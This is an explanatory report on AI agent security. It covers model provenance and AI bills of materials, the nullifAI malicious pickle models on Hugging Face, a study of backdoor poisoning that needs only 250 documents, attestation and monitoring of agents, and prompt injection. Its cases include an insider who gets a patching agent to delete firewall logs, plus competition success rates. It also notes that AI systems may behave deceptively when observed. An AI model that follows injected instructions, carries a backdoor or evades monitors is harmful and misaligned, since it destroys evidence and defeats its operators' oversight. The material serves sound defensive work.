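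The calendar package has a level 3 record, which identifies the source repository and the exact version of the code. A record at this level makes a hidden change during the build unlikely. The package could still be harmful, because a malicious programmer can put harmful code in the source and build it on a secure service.

The model has no build record. A training run could in principle produce one, with the datasets as the source and the weights as the product, but few developers publish anything like it. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends reproducible builds, in which users rebuild a model from its components and check that they get the same hash. This can work for the calendar package, but hardly any operator could afford to retrain a large model, and two training runs rarely give exactly the same weights.

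#### The registry

The company's registry then looks roughly like this:

| | Model | Dataset | Calendar package |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash | Matches the developer's | Computed by the company | Matches the repository's |
| Signature | Valid | The company's own, made on arrival | Valid |
| Signer | The developer's release account | The employee | The project's build service |
| Build record | None | None, only a description of the sources | SLSA level 3 |
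| Decision | Approved for testing | Approved after a manual check of a sample | Approved for one calendar |

Fine-tuning produces a new model that the developer's hash and signature no longer match. The operator has to compute a new hash, sign the new model, and record the original model and the dataset as its sources. The same applies if the operator prunes or compresses a model, which the Australian Cyber Security Centre also suggests. This may break up malware hidden in the weights, but it often reduces performance. An operator should therefore verify the developer's signature before making any of these changes.

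### The AI bill of materials

A bill of materials contains what the supplier declares, unlike the registry, which contains what the company found out for itself. The G7 agencies set out the idea in June 2025 in BSI's *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) and followed it with a more detailed list in May 2026. The list has 50 elements by a simple count of its tables, though Friedman and Leiserson count 48.

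Ten of the elements describe the bill of materials itself, including its author, date and signature. Nine cover the system as a whole, such as its producer, its components and the flow of data between them. Thirteen describe each model, including its producer, version, licence, hash and training methods, and a description that covers known limitations and any earlier model it was derived from. Ten describe each dataset, including its sensitivity, licence and provenance, meaning who created it and how they collected, cleaned and labelled the data. The remaining eight cover infrastructure, security measures and performance.

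The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group wants the bill of materials to include several elements that are particularly useful for agents: the tools a system uses, the external services it calls, the protocols agents use to communicate with each other, and any defences against prompt injection. The group considered including the system's level of autonomy but decided against it because jurisdictions may treat autonomy differently. This omission is unfortunate because a compromised agent that can send messages is much more dangerous than one that can only draft them.

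Suppliers mostly write bills of materials in one of two open formats, CycloneDX or SPDX. CycloneDX added fields for machine learning models in version 1.5 in 2023 and reached version 1.7 in October 2025. SPDX added profiles for AI and datasets in version 3.0 in 2024. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* cites the 2021 edition of the international SPDX standard, which predates those profiles. A buyer who asks for "SPDX" without specifying a version may therefore receive a file with no fields for datasets.

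CISA and its partners published their list of elements for all software, including AI, in July 2026. They added the hash of each component and the author's signature, but nothing specific to AI. They also expect the author to state whether each missing item is unknown or deliberately withheld, which helps a buyer tell whether a supplier does not know where its data came from or is choosing not to disclose it.

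The law requires less than the guidance recommends. As CISA notes, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of products with digital elements to include a software bill of materials in their technical documentation. The EU's AI Act requires documentation of training data and its provenance but, according to Friedman and Leiserson, does not require an AI bill of materials as such.

Friedman and Leiserson think the G7 list cannot serve as a baseline. It is not mandatory, and elements such as "security controls" are so open-ended that two suppliers could fill them in quite differently. They propose a shorter core, mainly names, versions, hashes, licences, suppliers and, for models, the lineage. They would leave a dataset's ultimate origin, country and processing history for later, because nobody yet has a consistent way to record them. Unfortunately, those fields would be the most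 useful for assessing poisoning, but a short core that suppliers complete is still more useful than 50 elements of which half are blank.

Friedman and Leiserson call the use of AI bills of materials "nascent". They know of several companies that offer to create them, at least two open-source projects, and more than one major contractor that claims to keep them internally.

Bills of materials are useful mainly after something has gone wrong. If researchers find that a popular dataset contains malicious examples, an operator with complete bills of materials can search them to find within minutes which of its agents are affected. The search works only if the supplier listed that dataset, and a signature on the bill of materials shows who wrote it but doesn't guarantee that it is complete. CISA and its partners leave accuracy and completeness outside the scope of their elements, but suggest that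 organisations use analysis tools to look for software components a supplier has left out.

### Two malicious models on Hugging Face

The Australian Cyber Security Centre mentions 2025 research in which malicious model files got past the security checks of popular sharing platforms, but gives no names. One case that fits this description is nullifAI, which involved two models on Hugging Face and was reported and named by the security company ReversingLabs in February 2025.

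Both models used pickle, a Python format that stores an object together with instructions for rebuilding it. A program that loads a pickle file carries out these instructions, whoever wrote them. The malicious code was at the beginning of each file and opened a connection to an outside server, from which an attacker could control the machine. The rest of the file was broken, so loading it ended in an error, but only after the malicious code had run.

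Hugging Face's scanner for dangerous pickle files did not flag the malicious models that ReversingLabs reported, because the attacker had compressed them in an unusual way and the scanner could not properly handle a broken file. The unusual compression also prevented the standard loading function from opening them. ReversingLabs thought the models were more likely a proof of concept than part of a real campaign. Hugging Face removed them within a day of the report.

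The employee's hash comparison would not have helped, because the download was exactly what the attacker had uploaded. A signature alone would not have helped either, because he could have signed the files from his own account. Checking who signed them would have worked, provided that she was looking for a model from a known developer. Accepting only file formats that contain weights and no executable code would also have worked, and is simpler. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends such formats and says they rarely have significant downsides. For a small operator, this is probably the most worthwhile measure in the guidance, since it needs no keys, certificates or registry.

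A safe format stops code that runs on loading. It does nothing about what the model has learned.

### How little poisoned data an attacker needs

A model with a backdoor behaves normally unless its input contains a particular trigger. An attacker can create the backdoor by adding training examples that pair the trigger with the behaviour they want. Until 2025, many researchers assumed that the attacker would have to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make larger models harder to poison because they train on more data.

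Souly, Rando, Chapman and colleagues tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), a joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. The amount of training text was proportional to model size, so the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training text. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text. They trained each configuration three times, for a total of 72 models.

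Each poisoned document began with a passage from an ordinary text, followed by the word SUDO in angle brackets, which served as the trigger. The rest of the document was several hundred randomly chosen tokens (the word fragments that models process). A successfully poisoned model would produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared in its input. The researchers measured this by comparing how unpredictable the model's output was with and without the trigger.

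One hundred poisoned documents did not reliably create the backdoor, but 250 did at every model size. For the largest model, 250 documents amounted to about 0.00016% of the training text. The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share. The same pattern held for existing models fine-tuned to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how many poisoned ones the attack needed.

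The study is limited because it tested gibberish output, which is easy to teach a model and does little harm. It does not establish whether the result holds for much larger models or for more complex behaviour, such as inserting flaws into program code. An attacker can easily write 250 documents but may have difficulty getting them past any filters the developer uses and into the training data.

Even so, the result weakens some of the advice on data. The NSA and its partners, who wrote before the study appeared, suggest adding clean data to "outnumber" the poisoned examples until the model forgets them, provided the poisoned examples are few. In the experiments they were very few, and more clean data did not help. The agencies also suggest distinguishing attacks from the gradual ageing of a model by looking for abrupt changes in performance, which attacks tend to cause. This method would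 miss a backdoor that nobody has triggered, because it does not change the model's performance.

Tests in quarantine have the same problem. The plumbing company can send its model a thousand ordinary booking requests and get good replies to all of them, because none of the requests contains the trigger. Filtering the data beforehand is more promising, and documents full of random tokens would be easy to spot. But the agencies acknowledge that subtle edits that look valid to a human reviewer are harder to defend against.

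Checking a signature detects none of this, because the developer may sign the model without knowing about the poisoned documents. The fine-tuning result matters most to the plumbing company, since its dataset of conversations comes from outside and is small enough for people to read. Reading a few thousand conversations takes an employee several days, but the company can do it, whereas it cannot check the developer's original training data.

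### Closed models behind an API

Many operators use a closed model through an API, an interface that lets one program use another over a network. They receive only the model's outputs, so they have no model file to hash or signature to verify. The encrypted connection shows that they have reached the provider's server, but not which model produced the answer. If the reply includes a model name and version, they have to trust the provider that these are correct.

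The guidance offers less to organisations that use AI systems deployed by others, and the 2024 deployment guidance from the NSA and its partners explicitly excludes them. Under the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group's rules, anyone who writes a bill of materials without access to the model file marks the file's hash as unknown. Many of the largest commercial developers also treat their training data and its lineage as trade secrets, according to Friedman and Leiserson, so the fields on origin will often be empty for the models that people use most. Friedman and Leiserson still want the format to include those fields, with each gap recorded as a known unknown, because they hope that visible gaps will put pressure on suppliers.

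If the provider offers dated versions of its model, the operator can choose one instead of the label that always points to the newest. The operator can also send the model the same set of requests every week and compare the answers. This would show, for example, if a booking agent had begun to quote prices. It would not reveal a backdoor, and different answers would not prove that the provider had swapped the model, because a model's answers vary anyway.

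For the rest, the operator depends on the provider's promises. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends contract terms that restrict the use of the customer's data for training, grant audit rights, require continuity of service and assign responsibility for each part of security. It also wants suppliers to report vulnerabilities and incidents as soon as they discover them. An operator could usefully add a right to notice before the provider changes or withdraws a model.

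The NSA and its partners suggest requiring a formal certification that a provider's systems are free from "known compromised data". Because this covers only "known" compromised data, a provider that never looked for poisoned data could sign it. A better clause would require the provider to describe how it filters its data and to show test results. The agencies mention such evidence too, but say only that providers should ideally supply it.

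Friedman and Leiserson favour terms that oblige the supplier to know its own components and to answer questions about them. If a poisoned dataset were discovered, the customer could ask whether the supplier had trained on it, and the supplier would have to answer but would not have to publish its full list of sources. In the payment card industry, a private standard already requires companies to inventory the software components in their custom programs. A US statute goes further and requires government contractors to certify that they do not use hardware components from three named Chinese companies.

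Such statements, which procurement staff often call attestations although they involve no cryptographic evidence, give the customer a claim for breach of contract if they are false, but they do not verify anything. In government contracts, a false statement can also bring penalties. Friedman and Leiserson warn that if requirements are vague and suppliers certify their own compliance, suppliers may have too little reason to collect the data at all. They would combine contract terms with a fixed timetable for full bills of materials.

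A defence ministry can negotiate all this, but the plumbing company will have to accept the provider's standard terms. Realistically, it can read those terms, compare two or three providers, and limit the harm a bad model could do by keeping the agent's access narrow.

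## Checking a running agent: attestation, monitoring and logs

Contract clauses and signatures on stored files cover an agent until it starts running. After that, the operator needs to know whether the running program is still the approved one and whether it is doing what the operator approved. In the May 2026 guidance, ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend practices for checking both. Their example of the patching agent is a good test of these practices because every part of that agent works as designed.

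### The patching agent

This agent deletes a company's firewall logs when a malicious insider outside the privileged IT group asks it to install a patch and clean up the logs. The agent has permission to delete the logs, and no part of the system checks whether the insider also has that permission.

The agencies do not explain what the insider wanted to hide. A firewall log lists the network connections the firewall allowed or refused. If he had copied customer records to an outside server the night before, the log would contain the time and the server's address, which an investigator would look for first.

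Seven practices in the guidance are relevant to this request, and all are voluntary. The agencies divide them between their deployment and operation lists and do not say which would have stopped the insider.

### Attestation step by step

The agencies recommend, in a single bullet, that agents prove by cryptographic attestation that they are running "expected and unmodified code". They do not explain how. In the usual design, the evidence comes from a chip or processor feature underneath the agent, and a separate computer, the verifier, judges it. For the patching agent, this could work as follows:

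1. **Approval.** The IT department tests a version of the agent and records the hashes of its code, model files and configuration. These are the approved values.
2. **Measurement.** When the agent's machine starts, each piece of software hashes the next one before running it and passes the hash to a protected register in the chip. Software cannot overwrite this register. The chip joins the register's current value *r* to the new hash *h*, hashes the two together and stores the result, so that *r* becomes *H*(*r* ‖ *h*). The final value depends on every component and on the order in which they loaded.
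3. **Fresh challenge.** The verifier sends a random number that it has not used before. Without it, an attacker could record a good report on Monday, change the agent, and send the same report again on Tuesday.
4. **Signed report.** The chip signs the register's value together with the random number, using a private key that is not supposed to leave the chip. A certificate from the manufacturer links the matching public key to a genuine chip.
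5. **Comparison.** The verifier checks the certificate, the signature and the random number, and compares the register's value with the approved one. If everything matches, it issues the agent a short-lived credential for the update server.

The credential in the last step makes attestation enforceable. If the system only logs a failed report, the altered agent keeps patching.

This kind of attestation would detect whether an intruder had added code to the agent, swapped its model file or restored an old version with a known flaw. It would also detect a change to the operator's standing instructions if the operator had included them in the measurement. It cannot cover the agent's memory in the same way, because the memory's contents change with every task and nobody can approve their hash in advance.

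Another difficulty is that the register describes what the machine loaded, possibly weeks ago. The agencies also recommend fresh cryptographic proofs before every privileged call, but a new signature on an old measurement does not show that the program in memory is still intact.

Every legitimate update changes a hash, so the IT department has to approve the new value before the update goes out. A patching agent multiplies this work if the company's other devices also use attestation, because each round of patches changes their measurements too. If the company forgets to approve the new values, it will lock out its laptops.

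An operator can measure only the software on its own machines. If the agent calls a closed model over an API, the provider would have to attest the machine that runs the model.

### What confidential-computing hardware adds

After an ordinary measured start, an administrator of the machine can still read or change the agent in memory. Confidential computing prevents this. The processor encrypts the memory of a program or a whole virtual machine and blocks access by the operating system, other programs and the machine's administrators. It also measures what it loads into the protected area and signs a report of the measurements. Recent server processors and some AI accelerators offer this.

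Attestation is most useful for an agent on rented servers. The operator still has to trust the chip's manufacturer and whoever wrote the protected code, but needs to trust the cloud company's staff much less. The operator can also release the agent's credentials, or the key to an encrypted model, only to a machine whose attestation report matches the approved value.

The protection is weaker against someone with physical access to the machine. Data travels between the processor and separate memory chips, and in 2025 academic researchers used inexpensive equipment on that connection to undermine the protection of server processors from both Intel and AMD. In some cases they recovered keys that sign attestation reports. An attacker with such a key can produce a valid report for a machine that has no protection. Manufacturers generally don't guarantee protection against physical attacks of this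 kind.

An operator therefore still depends on the data centre's locks and staff vetting. The plumbing company's server might sit in a back office, where confidential computing would protect it better against a remote intruder than against a dishonest employee with a key to the room.

### An approved agent with a bad instruction

The patching agent passes attestation because its code, model and configuration are the ones the IT department tested. The register therefore holds the approved value, and the verifier issues the credential. The insider's prompt arrives afterwards, as input. Adding the prompt to the measurement would not help, because requests differ from day to day and nobody could approve their hashes beforehand. Confidential computing would not help either, because it protects the agent from interference but does not stop it from deleting the logs.

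As with any prompt injection, the operator has to rely on controls that look at tasks and actions.

The agencies' integrity checks on task definitions and constraints are more relevant to the problem. For example, an IT department could write and sign the task definition "install approved patches on all company devices and change no other files". The software around the model would verify the signature before each run to detect whether somebody had edited the stored definition.

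Whether the check stops the insider depends on how the agent accepts work. If the agent takes free-text requests in addition to the signed definition, the check passes, because the insider's request enters the prompt without changing the definition. The model may or may not give the signed text priority. If the agent accepts only signed tasks, the request fails because the insider has no key. However, an agent that runs only jobs signed in advance is less flexible and not very different from an ordinary patch scheduler, which may well be the better tool for patching.

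The agencies also suggest comparing an agent's active objectives with an approved specification before it acts. This check would flag "Clean up the firewall logs" as an unapproved objective. But ordinary software cannot easily compare two passages of natural language, so another model would probably have to do it, and that model can also be wrong.

### Baselines and stated intentions

A behavioural baseline is a record of what an agent normally does, such as which folders it writes to, at what hours and how often. The patching agent normally replaces program files, so a monitor with a good baseline should raise an alarm if the agent deletes firewall logs on every device in one morning. The agencies allow for alerts or pauses, but an alert alone would reach the security team after the logs were gone.

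The baseline would be less useful if the agent regularly cleared old files to make room for updates, because the deletion would look like a larger version of a routine task. It would be useless if the insider had been making such requests while the company was recording the agent's normal behavior.

Practitioners have trouble monitoring deployed AI systems. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) draws on a review of 87 papers and three workshops that NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held in 2025. Experts from more than ten federal agencies attended the workshops, along with about 200 from industry and academia. The paper sorts workshop remarks and excerpts from the literature into six kinds of monitoring: functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. It catalogues what people find difficult,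 but does not test any monitoring tool or measure how often monitors fail.

Participants questioned whether anyone had established baselines, and wanted agreed thresholds at which a deviation would trigger a review. An agent can perform the same task differently each time, so its baseline has to be a range, and more misuse can fall within that range as it gets wider.

Comparing the agent's stated intention with its observed action would not help here, because the patching agent would say it was going to install the patch and clean up the logs, and then do both. The comparison is meant for other failures, such as an agent reporting that it installed a patch it had skipped. Even then, it relies on the agent accurately stating what it is trying to do. Rao and colleagues list deceptive behaviour as the one barrier specific to security monitoring, because a system may present itself differently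 when observed.

### A thousand false alarms for ten real ones

Suppose a large company's agents take 1,000,000 actions a day, of which 10 are harmful. A monitor detects 99% of the harmful actions and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of the harmless ones. Each day it catches 0.99 × 10 = 9.9 harmful actions and raises 0.001 × 999,990, or about 1,000, false alarms, so about 1% of its alarms are real. If each alarm takes five minutes to examine, reviewing them all takes about 84 hours a day, or the full-time work of ten or eleven people.

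The cause is the rarity of harmful actions, which statisticians call a low base rate. Harmless actions are so numerous that even a tiny error rate among them outweighs everything the monitor gets right. The same calculation with other figures shows what would help:

| Monitor | Real alarms a day | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% detection, 0.1% false alarms | 9.9 | 1,000 | 1% |
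| 100% detection, 0.1% false alarms | 10 | 1,000 | 1% |
| 99% detection, 0.01% false alarms | 9.9 | 100 | 9% |
| 99% detection, 0.001% false alarms | 9.9 | 10 | 50% |
| Two monitors like the first that must agree, with unrelated errors | 9.8 | 1 | 91% |

Each tenfold cut in false alarms removes most of the wasted work, while perfect detection would change very little. A buyer who hears that a product detects 99% of attacks should therefore ask what its false-alarm rate is and what kind of traffic the vendor measured it on.

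The ratio of false alarms to real ones is the same for a small firm. If the plumbing company's agent takes 200 actions a day and the same proportion are harmful, the company can expect one harmful action every 500 days and a false alarm every five days. The employee who checks the alarms will have dismissed about a hundred false ones before the first real one.

One remedy is to monitor fewer actions. Suppose that 2,000 of the large company's million daily actions alter or delete logs, and that these include 5 of the 10 harmful ones. If the same monitor checked only those 2,000, it would raise about two false alarms and five real ones. The company would depend on other controls to catch the other five harmful actions. SC Media's *How to Build an AI Agent Incident Response Program* describes the same trade-off between narrow detection rules, which miss new kinds of failure, and broad ones,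 which wear out staff with alerts about legitimate but unusual behaviour.

These rates are illustrative, and an operator would struggle to work out its own, because calculating a detection rate requires knowing which actions were harmful. According to Rao and colleagues, such reliable reference data are often late, expensive or missing once a system is in use. The participants also reported that there are no trusted standards for monitoring tools, and that organisations may not know what to do when they find an anomaly.

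### Independent monitors

The agencies recommend several independent monitoring systems that check the agent's reports against system logs. The figures for two monitors in agreement show how much this could help, but they assume that the monitors' errors are independent. Two monitors that run on the same model or were trained on the same examples will tend to make the same mistakes. If the second monitor repeated half of the first one's false alarms, about 500 would remain instead of one.

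Monitors are less likely to make the same errors when they watch different things. In the patching case, one monitor could check the requests that reach the agent, while another, without access to those requests, could watch for firewall logs that suddenly become shorter. The second would detect the deletion however the insider worded his request, but too late to prevent it unless the monitor could pause the agent after the first few devices.

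The agencies suggest that a secondary agent check each new task against policy before the first agent carries it out. This could stop the insider if the policy allowed only the IT group to request log deletions and the secondary agent received the requester's identity from a trustworthy source. A name in the prompt isn't enough, because it could be false.

Monitors also need protection, because an agent with write access across the file system might otherwise be able to change a monitor's settings during an ordinary update. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) includes validating and securing monitors among its ten voluntary practices. The operator should also test the monitor from time to time with a harmless imitation of a forbidden action, since a dashboard looks the same whether the monitor has stopped working or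 there have been no forbidden actions to report.

### Logs out of the agent's reach

The agencies advise operators to isolate agents in enclaves without write access to logs, a simpler control that would have defeated the insider's purpose. The patching agent might still have tried to delete the firewall logs, but the attempt would have failed and left a trace.

This is hard to achieve on the devices themselves. The company gave the agent broad write access because updates can affect almost any folder, and the firewall logs are on the same disks. The practical solution is for each device to send its log entries to a separate server as it writes them. The agent has no credential for that server, so the insider can at most get the agent to delete the local copies.

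The same rule should apply to records of the agent's behaviour. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, recommends relying on the logs of the systems that receive an agent's requests and treating the agent's own account as an unverified claim. His company has a commercial interest in the subject, but the reasoning holds because the update server, the firewall and the identity service each keep their own record of the agent's requests, which the agent does not write.

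As in the procurement example, such logs can still mislead if they record only that a trusted agent used valid permissions. They must also link each action to the request that led to it and the person who made that request.

ASD's ACSC and its partners warn that long chains of reasoning and large amounts of context make agents' logs very big, and that much of the content is repetitive or irrelevant to oversight. Rao and colleagues found that logs are often scattered over many machines, and that communication delays prevent anyone from recording the state of all agents at the same instant. An investigator may have to reconcile the clocks of several systems to tell whether the insider's prompt came before a particular deletion.

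Participants in NIST's workshops said that some organisations avoid monitoring because of its cost, and that long agent tasks are particularly expensive to monitor. The plumbing company can reasonably start with the logs its mail and calendar services already keep, and check that the agent's credential cannot delete them. Rao and colleagues cite a White House budget office memorandum that sets continuous monitoring requirements for US federal agencies. The Five Eyes guidance does not impose such requirements on private operators.

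### Reviewing a request to delete logs

The seventh practice is to hold any request to delete logs or audit records until a person has reviewed it. This practice fits the patching case most closely, and the agencies probably had such a case in mind. It also avoids overwhelming reviewers with false alarms. An agent should seldom need to delete a log, and a reviewer who gets, say, three requests a month has time to look at each one.

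The rule has to apply to the action, regardless of how the request is worded. The insider never used the word "delete", so a filter that searches prompts for it would have let him through. The software around the model, or better still the file system, can instead hold every attempt to remove a file from the log folders.

The reviewer also needs to see who made the original request. A busy administrator might approve "patching agent requests removal of old firewall logs" as routine maintenance. Seeing the name of an employee outside the IT group would prompt the administrator to ask why that person wanted the logs removed. The insider must not be able to approve his own request, as he could if the agent sent the question back to whoever had given it the task.

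Companies eventually have to delete logs to save space or comply with privacy law. The log server can do this by removing entries after a fixed period. The patching agent then has no legitimate reason to delete a log, so the operator can refuse any such request without sending it to a reviewer.

### Reconstructing what happened

If the deletion succeeds anyway, someone has to investigate how it happened. NIST held a workshop on AI incidents on 14 May 2026 and published its report on 2 November. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), the notice announcing the report, gives the number of participants as more than 400. SI stands for "super intelligence", the term US executive agencies have used in place of "AI" since a 2026 executive order, and it implies no particular level of capability. Like the earlier study by Rao and colleagues, the report collects practitioners' views and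 does not measure how well any method works.

According to ExecutiveGov, participants thought that ordinary monitoring of networks, devices and identities may miss prompt injection, changes in a model's behaviour and unauthorised actions by agents. They recommended "reasoning-layer telemetry", data that a running system sends out about what happens between the prompt and the action. In the patching case, ordinary monitoring would show an approved program deleting files that it had permission to delete. Only a record of the prompt would show that an employee had asked for this. A record of the model's reasoning could also show how it came to treat the deletion as part of the job, although such records do not always reliably explain what produced the action.

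SC Media recommends feeding data about agents into the security tools that a company's analysts already use. It warns that a separate monitoring system for agents would become "a second console nobody watches". The Five Eyes agencies likewise view the security of agents as part of ordinary cyber security.

Investigators may also be unable to reproduce an incident, because an agent can respond differently to the same prompt. The evidence therefore has to exist before anyone knows an incident has occurred. According to the summary of a talk by Kyriakos Lambros of the security company Zenity in NIST's *Speakers, Presenters, Panelists* (2026), forensic work fails without a "reproducibility envelope" captured beforehand. Robert Saul of Amazon Web Services recommended setting up prompt logs, and baselines for detecting changes in a model, before they are needed.

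SC Media gives a more concrete list of what to preserve. For the patching agent, it would include:

- the insider's prompt and the rest of the model's context
- the tools the agent could call and what it was able to do with them
- its actions, with a trace of the decisions behind them
- a record of who had given the agent its authority and who had passed on the task
- its outputs, and the devices and systems they affected
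- a snapshot of its configuration

A model provider or cloud company may hold some of this evidence in records that the operator never sees, so workshop participants wanted contracts to cover audit rights, notice of incidents and the preservation of evidence. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports a tension between preserving prompts, outputs and records of tool use for investigators and protecting the sensitive information they may contain. The plumbing company's prompts contain customers' addresses and when they are at home. The company could keep full prompts for a few weeks and only the list of actions for longer, but an investigation that started after the prompts were deleted couldn't use them.

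### Containing an agent that has many devices

In an ordinary intrusion, responders often disconnect the infected computer from the network. Disconnecting one computer would achieve little against the patching agent, because it works on every device in the company through its credentials. ExecutiveGov reports that the workshop participants recommended containment by authorisation, in which responders withdraw or narrow the agent's permissions wherever it is running.

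Withdrawing all of an agent's access at once can also do damage. Saul pointed out that responders may have to choose between stopping an agent mid-task and isolating a data source that other systems depend on. If the company revokes the patching agent's credential halfway through, some of its devices have the security patch and the rest remain open to attack. Removing only the agent's permission to touch logs would be better, because the patching could continue. That requires separate permissions for the two activities, which the company in the agencies' example had not created. The US practices of October 2026 address full shutdown and recovery.

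It is also uncertain which response plan would apply. In *AI Incident Management*, their slides for the workshop, Raunak and Cihon (2026) proposed two categories. In the first, somebody compromises an AI system's security, for instance by prompt injection. In the second, an AI system causes harm through misuse or malfunction. The patching agent case seems to fit both. The insider had no authority to give the instruction, which makes it an injection in the sense used here. But he used the agent through its normal interface and it worked as designed, which looks more like misuse. Under the October practices, the case would not count as a control incident, a term NIST, NSA and CISA reserve for actions that neither the operator nor an adversary directed.

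NIST plans to revise SP 800-61, its main incident response guidance. According to MeriTalk, it is considering one part on attacks against AI systems and possibly another on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. It may also update its guidance on managing logs, but has set no deadlines. Until the new guidance is published, an operator would do well to write a single plan that begins with what the agent did and what it can still reach, and to classify the incident later.

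### Agents as defenders

The patching agent is a security tool, and agencies expect to see more of them. In its July notice on the Hugging Face break-in, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) called agents a potential "force multiplier" for defenders and encouraged organisations to keep exploring AI to improve their cyber security. It also noted that OpenAI had deliberately left safeguards off for the test, so the models' conduct did not reflect normal deployment.

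The notice gives no figures on how much agents help defenders and does not name suitable tasks. Sorting alarms is an obvious candidate. An agent that could correctly dismiss 900 of the thousand false alarms would save the large company about 75 hours of work a day. But the agent would be another monitor that can make errors, and any real alarm it dismissed would never reach a person. It would also have to read log entries containing text written by attackers, who could use that text for prompt injection.

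Defensive work also tends to require wide access. An agent that patches devices, blocks connections or disables accounts needs powers that an intruder would want, so least privilege is hardest to apply where it is most important. It helps to follow the Australian Signals Directorate's advice to start with lower-risk uses, monitor the agent live, set alerts for unauthorised behaviour, keep full logs and have a means of interrupting the agent. An operator following this advice might first let an agent read alarms and propose responses, without the power to carry them out. If the proposals proved sound, the operator could let it install patches on a few test machines, with the logs kept on a server the agent could not reach.

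## Tools and interfaces: prompt injection and malicious components

An agent that helps with defence has to read logs that attackers can write to. Most other agents have the same weakness, because their work is mostly reading text from outside and acting on it.

### Where an agent's text comes from

The plumbing company writes only the standing instructions in the text that reaches the booking agent's model. The rest can come from several other places:

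- Data sources supply customers' emails, attachments and calendar entries. If the agent can search the web, they also supply whatever strangers have published there.
- Tools send their results back to the model. Each tool also comes with a description, which the model reads before it decides which tool to call.
- Memory supplies notes that the agent saved during earlier tasks.
- Other agents send requests and answers, which may repeat text they have read elsewhere.

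Anyone who can write to one of these sources can attempt a prompt injection, which is why ASD's ACSC and its partners say that every component widens the attack surface. Memory is a particular problem because its contents last. A malicious email affects the task in which the agent reads it, but if the agent saves a note based on it, the note returns in later tasks and looks like the agent's own work.

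Tool descriptions can mislead a model even without an injected command. According to the agencies, models choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often, so a supplier who calls its calendar connector the most reliable one has an advantage over a supplier who only describes what the connector does. The agencies ask developers to write all descriptions in one consistent format and avoid persuasive language. An operator can do this for the tools it installs, but it can't control the descriptions of tools that an agent discovers while running.

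### Why prompt injection differs from SQL injection

Most programs query databases in a language called SQL. Suppose the plumbing company's website asks for a surname and pastes the answer into a query. A visitor can type SQL instead of a surname, and the database will execute it. Parameterised queries completely prevent this attack, which is called SQL injection. The programmer sends the command and the surname separately, and the database never treats the surname as a command, whatever it contains.

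Language models have no equivalent remedy, as David C, technical director for platforms research at NCSC-UK, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* in December 2025. In his example, a recruiter asks a model to score a CV in which the candidate has hidden an instruction to approve him. The model receives the recruiter's request and the CV as one sequence of tokens and predicts what comes next. Developers can mark where the CV begins and ends, or train the model to give the recruiter's words priority, but both methods try to impose a distinction between instructions and data that the model does not make internally.

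David C therefore thinks that prompt injection may never be eliminated the way parameterised queries eliminate SQL injection. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". A programmer could fix the compiler in Hardy's story of the confused deputy by making it specify whose authority it was using for each file, but that fix does not work for a model that cannot reliably identify the source of the text it processes.

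This argument is about what can be guaranteed, not how often attacks succeed. Training may make them rare, and someone may invent a model that processes instructions and data separately. But an operator deciding whether to let an agent make payments needs to know the worst case, and the argument is sound about that. David C advises designers to assume that an attacker can do anything the agent's tools allow. If the system's owner cannot accept the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong choice. The plumbing company could probably accept this risk for bookings, which staff can correct by phone, but not for its bank account.

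David C also compares prompt injection to SQL injection, which became known in the 1990s. When SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, few of the websites that relied on SQL had dealt with the risk. Defaults improved only after a decade of breaches, and the flaw is now rare in websites. He fears a similar wave of breaches as companies add AI to most of their applications. The outlook for prompt injection is arguably worse because agent developers have no complete remedy, whereas website developers had one and were slow to use it.

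His article is non-binding advice from an agency's blog, but he links its practical steps to ETSI's baseline requirements for AI systems, which a customer could write into a contract.

### How often attacks succeed

In 2025, the security company Gray Swan, working with the UK AI Security Institute, ran a public competition in which people attacked 22 AI agents in 44 simulated deployments. Of 1.8 million attempts, more than 60,000, or about one in thirty, caused an agent to break its rules, for example by disclosing data or making a forbidden payment. The organisers then tried a selection of the strongest attacks on 19 models. Nearly all the models broke most of the rules under test within 10 to 100 attempts, and larger or more capable models were not clearly safer.

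Gray Swan published the results of another competition in 2026. It covered only injections placed in material that an agent reads, such as emails, web pages and code, and attackers also had to keep the agent from revealing the attack in its reply. Participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded about 8,600 times. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%.

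The overall success rate was about 3% in both competitions, but the tasks and the rules for success differed, so the similar rates don't show that models had stopped improving. Comparing models within the 2026 competition is more useful. An operator who chose the most resistant model instead of the least would face about one seventeenth as many successful attacks for the same number of attempts.

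Even an attack success rate of 0.5% is only partly reassuring, because an attacker can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the probability of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With a 1% success rate and 100 attempts, this is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
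|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 8.5% | 59% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

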